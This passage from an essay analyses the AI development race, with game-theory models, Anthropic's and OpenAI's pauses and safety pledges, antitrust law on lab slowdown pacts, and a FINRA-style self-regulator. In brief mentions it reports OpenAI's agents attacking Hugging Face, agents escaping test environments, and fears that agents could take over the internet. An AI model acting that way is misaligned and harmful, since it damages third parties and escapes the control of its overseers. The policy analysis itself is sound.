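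Labs could also escape the dilemma without a law, because they make this choice many times. Suppose each lab holds back as long as the other does, and proceeds forever once the other cheats. A lab that cheats gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cheating brings no net gain if the lab values each round at least a third as much as the one before it.

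That kind of truce has two requirements that AI labs may not meet. Each lab must be able to see whether the other is cheating, but labs train their models in secret. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). There must also be later rounds in which a lab can retaliate against cheating. A lab may think that recursive self-improvement, using AI to build the next generation of AI, could settle the contest in one burst, which would leave it little reason to fear retaliation.

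### Who is missing from the game?

The table covers only two labs, and a third could get the 4 while both held back. Sacks replies that the others are too far behind. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is right, two leading labs could hold back for a few weeks and stay ahead, but not for a year unless others did too.

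People mention China most often as the competitor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about seven months behind, based on Epoch AI's work, and argues that they owe much of their progress to American labs. They train on American models' outputs (distillation), copy methods that American labs have already proven, and buy training data after its price has dropped. The article cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that American labs have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs make up about half of that through distillation. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy.

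ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American labs' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. Withholding finished models from the public might not reduce the lead, although it also wouldn't slow the underlying research. These estimates are rough, and evidence on distillation is scarce, but they still count against the common claim that America can't slow down at all unless China signs an agreement first. Amodei thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

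The table also leaves out the public. Suppose racing earned each lab 5 instead of 1 because other people bore most of the harm. Both labs would then be content to race, and neither would ask for a law. So legislators can't treat a lab's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. They also have to consider how delay would harm people outside the labs, such as patients waiting for a medicine that AI might help to find.

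The lab's view of the danger can also change the scores. Suppose racing is so dangerous that each lab scores −1 when both proceed. A lab whose rival proceeds now does better to hold back and score 0. So a lab that expects the race to end in disaster can't use the dilemma to justify joining in, unless it thinks its rival would probably cause the same disaster alone. In that case, holding back might also score −1, and the lab loses nothing by proceeding. Anthropic's case depends heavily on the belief that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.

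### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more detailed model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

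A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team is just as happy for a rival to win safely, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second best by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping just below s − d, which would give it a score of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it scores s × (1 − e). The second team stays behind as long as overtaking would score no more than that, which works out as:

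s ≤ d ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d ÷ e, or 1 if that is lower. It uses its lead to be safer, and a team that minds losing less chooses more safety with the same lead.

If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. When e, which measures how much teams mind losing, is 0.5, those gaps give a risk of disaster of one third with two teams and two thirds with five. Doubling e to 1 also raises the risk for two teams to two thirds. Adding competitors can therefore raise the risk as much as a stronger desire to win does.

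Armstrong and colleagues found that an extra team can reduce the risk if teams know only their own skill and hardly mind losing, because the best of many teams is likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions without losing its lead. They also found that teams generally take more risks when they know how capable the others are. This is a problem for labs that agree to slow down, because they have to check each other's progress. OpenAI has decided to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, which would help other labs check its progress but would also show them how close the race is.

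The model's percentages don't measure the real danger from AI, because it leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any lab had won. Safety always slows a team down in the model, but a real lab can sometimes sell a safer product for more. The model's teams also cannot sign agreements, and no government watches them.

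The model does help address Sacks's point that the leaders' advantage over everyone else is growing. In the model, that advantage would let the two leaders take more precautions only if they trusted each other. The leader's level of safety depends on its lead over the second team, not the third, and Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and the company pledged to pause if the safeguards were not ready, even if that meant accepting a score of 0.

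Anthropic had loosened a smaller promise by May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's 2023 policy had committed it to define its fourth level of safety before it reached the third. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections and no full definition of the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

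In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The blogger eido-askayo notes in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) that the new policy describes some future safeguards as difficult or impossible without collective action.

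The new position is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would expect of a leader, which takes only the precautions its lead allows. The change is understandable but not harmless. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and people who joined or praised the company may have believed it would keep the pledge even when that became difficult. Because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before anyone could test it, the company should expect outsiders to trust its next one less.

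### What did OpenAI's pauses cost?

OpenAI has publicly stopped more work than Anthropic has, mostly after accidents. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its latest models' training for two weeks. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said came at a "real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back a new model at the end of September that had done badly in safety evaluations.

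OpenAI has not said how much the pauses cost, and as a private company it doesn't have to publish accounts. But a quarter of its engineering projects is a lot to stop, and a shelved model brings in no revenue. These pauses show that a frontier lab can stop important work without a law requiring it or its main rival's agreement.

They are weaker evidence that a lab will slow down before something goes wrong. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has to find out why. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judged that Opus 5.5 had given it the best product on the market. OpenAI could reasonably feel that it had held back while Anthropic went ahead.

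### Anthropic's steps in September and November

*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let in embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would work together to control the pace of AI.
3. The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two needed governments or rivals to act.

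Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In January he thought it was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on. By September he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. China had not become any easier to negotiate with, so the change came from his view of the danger. Puel calls Anthropic's unilateral steps modest and the first of their kind from any lab. They were modest, but the 2023 pledge to pause was also unilateral, and keeping it would have required a much greater sacrifice.

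On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The company would delay it further if security and safety work was not ready, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company used the extra time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

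The six-week delay could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 per cent from the second. If the delay set back all of the company's growth by six weeks, and growth continued at that rate, revenue would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay, a loss of about $2.7 billion in a quarter the size of the third. This estimate is high because Anthropic can improve and sell other models in the meantime. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei says will recover some of the lost time.

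The 14-day wait delays Anthropic much less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because staff used AI in their work. Even if Anthropic lost all help from AI for 14 days and fell back to its old speed, it would end up only about a week behind. But its researchers can still use the previous model, so the real delay is probably a day or two. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt from the wait.

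Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks even the longer wait would allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is the most detailed attack on the November announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic also judges the 14 days for itself, since it draws the line between safety research and research that makes models more capable.

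The delay wasn't new either. Anthropic had listed it among the business risks in its 26 October prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before it sells shares. That earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a company that lies in a prospectus can face legal action, and Anthropic had little reason to invent a delay that might put investors off. Tech Trenches treats the repeated disclosure as publicity but concedes that Anthropic probably did move something.

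A better example of restraint that set a lab back may be Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But a lab can use a model internally before releasing it to customers, so a delay may reduce its revenue without slowing its research.

### Did the rivals follow?

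Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory predicts that other companies will copy good practices. To encourage this, he writes in his second essay, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says the theory works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead.

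Labs do sometimes copy each other's safety commitments. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading companies published their own. In September 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, and the White House later reached an agreement with several AI companies that encouraged similar steps. However, thezvi says neither lab has given its evaluators the full access it promised.

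These practices burden a lab much less than delaying its next model would. Hours after Amodei's November announcement, OpenAI published its own proposals for limits on superintelligence, but Tech Trenches notes that they had no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body. OpenAI had already paused its training that autumn because of security problems, not because candidates had told its recruiters about Anthropic. It is too early to know whether any other lab will adopt a waiting period. So far, the evidence for a race to the top is much stronger for policies and audits than for delays.

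thezvi has two objections to the theory. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care about, so other companies may get a false idea of what attracts talent. Also, Anthropic can pull its rivals towards better practices only by racing them towards more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. If Anthropic's example makes a competitor's tests slightly better but brings a dangerous model forward by six months, the public may be worse off, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

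### Revenue, investors and the stock market

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's sales in the quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. A lab that stopped releasing models would soon have little that customers want. Anthropic warned investors that, because of its safety measures, less cautious competitors might improve their models faster than it does. Based on his reading of the prospectus, thezvi says Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

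It has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, or about six at the pace of the third quarter. It must pay most of this whether or not its business grows. Google and Amazon both supply it, own shares in it and resell its products, so they have several reasons to want more sales.

Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors "to fund a race" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

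But these shareholders cannot order Amodei to hurry. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that they will have no voice in how Anthropic is run. A single special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company sells. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock. That would also hurt the founders, who own a lot of stock.

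Anthropic was not short of cash either. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it, even before the listing. It could survive a delay of six weeks or even six months, although it could not meet all of its commitments for long without growing. Investors did not panic over the six-week delay. The shares rose on the day Amodei published his essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

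Some critics think investors and suppliers will eventually determine what a lab does, whatever its founders want. Staying at the frontier takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and only large investors and technology companies can provide it. If one lab leaves a profitable model unreleased, they can fund another lab that will release one. The labs that remain at the frontier will then be those that act as if profit came first, even if everyone who works there cares about safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and he was back in charge within days.

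This argument explains which way the pressure pushes labs, but it overstates how strong the pressure is. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and remained at the frontier. OpenAI shelved a model and postponed its stock market listing, which Altman linked to safety, though Yeni Şafak reports that the company also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. A lab at the frontier can evidently give up some profit, though it has less room to do so the longer the delay lasts and the closer its competitors are.

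### A reason or an excuse?

The race is a good explanation for why a lab would want a rule that also covers its rivals. A lab that waited 90 days alone could fall three months behind a competitor, but it would lose little if every lab waited. Amodei can therefore recommend 60 to 90 days for all labs and adopt 14 for Anthropic without being a hypocrite. OpenAI makes the same case in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, saying shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

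Competition is a much poorer explanation for why the steps Anthropic takes alone are so small. If a 14-day wait sets the company back by a day or two of progress, it could probably wait a month. It could also let an outsider check that it waited, which would take almost nothing from its lead. Sacks is right that the two companies don't need a law to take such measures, and a lab that won't take them weakens its claim that only competition keeps it from slowing down.

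Sacks is less convincing about a long slowdown. Two labs might slow down by themselves for a few months, but their lead over the others would shrink, and each would have to trust that the other had really slowed down. A law could cover the other labs too and require inspections of all of them. Sacks's proposal relies on self-regulation alone, but Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

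The race becomes an excuse when a lab sets a condition that nobody can meet. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches described it as a pledge "that never has to be kept". If China has to join before anyone slows down, probably nobody will slow down for years, even though ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the American labs could start without it at acceptable risk. A sincere lab can name the competitors whose agreement would be enough and say how long it would then be willing to hold back.

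## Is an agreement among labs to slow down a safety measure or a cartel?

Two labs that don't trust each other to slow down could sign an agreement to do so. But competitors who agree to release less, or to release it later, are doing what a cartel does. When oil producers agree to pump less, the price rises and each earns more per barrel. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, customers would have only the current ones, and both companies could put off spending billions of dollars on training without fear that the other would overtake them. The American Conservative attributes the appeal of pacing for companies with such heavy costs to this saving.

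In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he thought it would help for the American government to mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them. Enabling them would not require the government to take part, but it would require what he called a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days after he published the essay, four consumers filed a lawsuit alleging an illegal agreement among the labs.

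### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts apply it in two ways. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, meaning the companies cannot defend them by giving good reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

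The question arises only if labs have made an agreement. A company acting alone may delay a model for as long as it likes, so Anthropic's postponement of training from November to January is lawful if no one else was involved in the decision.

### If two labs delay training by three months

If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would train a new frontier model for three months, a court could well call this a limit on output and condemn it without hearing any evidence about safety. The labs would ask for the rule of reason, perhaps arguing that they were delaying research, not holding back a finished product. Even if the court agreed to apply it, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would be an obstacle.

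The engineers' society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and an industry that disagrees has to persuade Congress to change the law.

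Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward an AI pause because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. That doesn't clearly set AI apart from engineering, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The labs' agreement should be narrower than the engineering society's, which covered simple jobs as well as difficult ones. A halt to all frontier training would also be too broad. A pause that applied only to models that had failed a specified test would be easier to defend.

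Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He thinks the agreements are protected by the "ancillary restraints" doctrine, which lets competitors accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, said the labs had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect. His advice is sensible, but the project would have to be real, because a judge can tell when only the wording has changed.

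Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that comes close to such a project. Labs test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which stop work on similar models until someone has found a fix. In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, so the labs make no direct promises to each other. This is legally safer, but a failed test at one lab still stops work at others.

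A pause works only if the labs commit to it, check on each other and punish cheating. But a plaintiff would use evidence of these steps to prove that the labs had an agreement.

The consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September had no such document. Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei made the proposal, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

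The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks thin. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a suit by telephone customers who suspected an agreement because regional phone companies stayed out of each other's territory. The Court reasoned that each company might have had its own reasons to stay out. OpenAI had its own reasons to pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and endorsing pacing doesn't commit a company to a delay of any particular length. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it confirms private contact, but the companies may have discussed safety without discussing speed. The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as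 a sign that he knew about the legal risk. If courts accepted that, companies would be discouraged from requesting waivers.

A plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for three months, the damages would be $30 million, tripled to $90 million. Anthropic earned that much in about half a day in the third quarter of 2026. But business customers might claim much more, and the labs would probably worry more about an injunction or years of litigation than about paying $90 million.

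### If they agree on a common safety test

Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually judge these standards under the rule of reason. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can abuse the process. Allied Tube made steel pipe for electrical wiring. In 1980 a private fire-safety association was about to vote on whether to approve plastic pipe in its model code, which many states and cities copied into law. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

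A plastic-pipe manufacturer sued the steel companies and won. The Supreme Court held that the companies could not claim the legal protection lobbyists have, because the association was private and the companies had a financial interest in its decision. The Court did not object to safety standards that experts choose on the merits, under procedures that keep biased members from controlling the result.

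Two labs may therefore agree on a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but they should be careful about who writes it. Suppose the test gave credit for filters on a company's own servers but not for removing dangerous material from the training data. Open-weight developers would fail even if their models were harmless. They would have a strong complaint if employees of closed labs had outvoted everyone else, and a weaker one if independent experts had chosen the test for good reasons.

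Each lab should also decide for itself how to respond to the test result. If the labs jointly pressed cloud companies to refuse service to anyone who failed, that would start to look like a boycott.

A common standard can also make products less safe. Several European carmakers worked together on cleaning diesel exhaust, then agreed not to clean it beyond what the law required. The European Commission imposed fines of about $1 billion in 2021. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that AI labs could face similar accusations if they agreed not to adopt safety measures. A joint test should therefore set a minimum and leave every lab free to do more.

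In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased ones. The labs may instead have wanted to protect their secrets, which no change in the law would fix.

### If they jointly ask Congress for a law

The two labs would have strong legal protection if they jointly asked the government for a limit on AI, even if their motives were bad. In the 1950s, a group of railways campaigned against the trucking industry and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. In the resulting case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that competitors do not break the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law, even one that hurts their rivals. The Court extended this protection in a 1965 case about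 a miners' union, and lawyers now call the rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

The consumers suing the labs also have no objection to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If Congress passed a law requiring a pause, obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

The protection covers asking the government for a law, but not withholding a service to pressure it. In 1983 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in, and the Supreme Court later held that the boycott was illegal per se. If two labs agreed to stop releasing models until Congress passed their bill, the protection would not cover them either.

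American antitrust law therefore lets labs lobby together for a 90-day wait that binds the whole industry, but it may forbid them from first agreeing to the same wait among themselves. That seems perverse if the danger is urgent, but legislators can hear from smaller companies before they vote, while labs making a private deal don't have to consult them.

### Is a waiver permission to form a cartel?

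David Sacks had told the two labs to slow down without an exemption, and he called the request for one a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. His advice works if each lab acts alone, but if they act together without an exemption, they invite the kind of lawsuit the consumers filed.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern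 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

Ferguson's suspicion makes economic sense. Regulation can keep new companies out, and an antitrust exemption can let existing companies stop competing. A cartel needs both, because its high prices attract new competitors. But Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that in August he had described competition between developers of language models as "pretty ferocious". If so, customers have a lot to lose from a pact, but two labs would also struggle to maintain one while their competitors caught up.

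Other officials doubted that the labs needed a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that antitrust law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Lehane also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver.

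Labs can probably share safety information without an antitrust waiver. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, and the same reasoning should cover a warning that a model has learned to escape its test environment. But the 2014 statement did not cover agreements on output or release dates. Amodei's plan therefore needs a waiver for an agreement on speed more than for what he calls "safety conversations." Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, so critics can fairly ask to see the wording before they believe that the waiver is narrow.

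The American Conservative compares the plan with the National Recovery Administration of 1933, under which American industries wrote their own codes with government approval. Many codes set minimum prices, which Amodei has not proposed. The magazine also likens embedded evaluators to the published rates that railway cartels wanted so that members could catch anyone who secretly undercut the others. Cartels and safety pacts both need inspectors, but an evaluator who checks whether a lab has secured its models doesn't need to know the lab's prices.

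### Legal ways to cooperate

The simplest remedy is official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough. Labs would learn from guidance what federal officials intend to do, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue.

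A lab with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In July 2020 the department cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about factory capacity for Covid antibody treatments, on the understanding that they would not discuss prices. Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division in the autumn of 2026, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". A lab that believes its pact is harmless should take up the offer. A letter would not block private lawsuits, but it would make the terms public and show that the lab was willing to have them examined.

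Only Congress can create an exemption that also protects labs from private suits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual losses. It expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests adding a temporary exception for restrictions tied to a specific danger.

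The Defense Production Act of 1950 may be a better model, because it lets companies cooperate in an emergency under a plan that the government sponsors and supervises. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. This arrangement is close to the mediation Amodei asked for, with officials in charge instead of just giving permission.

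American and European officials have so far paid more attention to related problems than to an agreement to slow down. The FTC investigation of AI companies that became public on 30 September concerns how they disclose and contain dangerous incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) lists the consumers' suit as the new case about the slowdown, and reports that the European Commission adopted guidance on how dominant companies exclude competitors. That guidance covers abuse of dominance by a single company, not pacts between rivals. The EU's separate ban on pacts is in some ways more flexible than the American one. It allows an agreement that improves products or technology if customers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are no greater than necessary.

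### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis has proposed a more permanent arrangement, a standards body. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American stockbrokers' self-regulator. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent".

FINRA is a private organisation with public powers. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, every American brokerage firm has to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine brokers or ban them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve major rule changes and can reverse minor ones within 60 days. A broker who loses a case can appeal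 to the SEC and then to a federal court. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.

FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, has a mixed record on capture. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers, who were its members, but it overlooked behavior very like a cartel's, and the SEC censured it in 1996. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle lawsuits.

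Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had held senior positions at Nasdaq, and his firm was a FINRA member. But the SEC also missed the fraud despite repeated tips, so his case is poor evidence that self-regulation was to blame.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied FINRA's arbitration system, in which investors and brokerage firms choose arbitrators from the same random list. They found that arbitrators who tend to favour the industry are 40 per cent more likely to be chosen, because the firms have been through many cases and know whom to reject. A big AI lab would have the same advantage over a start-up facing its first hearing.

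Thomas, a Harvard law student who favours the model, would build the AI version on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and by April 2026 xAI was the only major frontier lab outside it. Members share safety research and information about threats. The forum cannot make anyone join or obey, and no agency approves its decisions. Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory for frontier labs and to give a new agency the final say over its decisions.

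Thomas doubts that incumbents could use the rules to keep others out, because complying would cost little compared with training a frontier model. But a rule can hurt a rival in other ways, and in a body of perhaps a dozen labs, every member would know which competitor a rule would hurt. It is much harder to aim a rule at one of 3,000 brokers. Thomas would also give each member a seat on the board, so with a dozen labs, the board would need at least 13 outside directors to outnumber them.

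Courts generally don't apply antitrust law to conduct that Congress has told the SEC to supervise, but self-regulators aren't completely exempt. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Dallas dealer without telling him why. An AI body would also need to respect due process, especially if it could cut a start-up off from the models it depends on.

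If Hassabis's body started its voluntary reviews before Congress passed a law, it would be more like the fire-safety association in *Allied Tube* than like FINRA, and a developer that it treated unfairly could sue its members. The risk of lawsuits might improve its early decisions.

### How to tell a safety pact from a cartel

If the labs' representatives discuss prices, customers or market shares, they are almost certainly running a cartel, because none of these has anything to do with whether a model is dangerous. Release dates are more difficult, since a safety pact may need them and they are also commercially valuable. The labs could give their dates to an evaluator, who would tell the others only whether each lab had kept its promise. It would also help to watch prices. A lab could promise by itself not to raise them during a pause. (If the labs made that promise together they would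 be fixing prices, which is illegal even when it helps customers.)

It also matters whether a pact restrains companies that are catching up. Suppose every lab agrees to increase its computing power by no more than 10 per cent. A leader with 100 units goes to 110, and a follower with 50 goes to 55, although it might otherwise have doubled to 100. The same percentage limit applies to both, but it protects the leader, as a production quota protects the biggest oil producer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists limits on training compute among the forms of coordination Amodei suggested. A pact that restrained only the most capable models would reduce the leaders' advantage, which a cartel would have little reason to seek.

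Outsiders, including competitors who were not invited to the talks, should be able to read the terms of any agreement to slow down. The public knows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working together, but knows little about what, if anything, they have agreed. The labs could let an antitrust official attend their talks, and could publish an agenda and minutes without giving away technical secrets.

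The labs should also agree on what would end the pact. If they stop training because their agents keep escaping from test environments, they should start again once an independent evaluator confirms that the agents can no longer escape. A fixed end date would help too, because the labs would have to justify any extension in public. If they fixed the problem and still didn't resume, or kept finding new reasons to wait while their profits rose, the FTC would have good reason to investigate.

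## Do labs lobby for the rules they call for in public?

A company's letter to a legislator reveals more about the rules it wants than an essay about the dangers of AI, which commits its author to very little. The letter names the clauses the company wants changed, so readers can work out who would benefit from each change. Lobbying disclosures reveal less, because American companies must report how much they spent and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took.

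### OpenAI's changing requests

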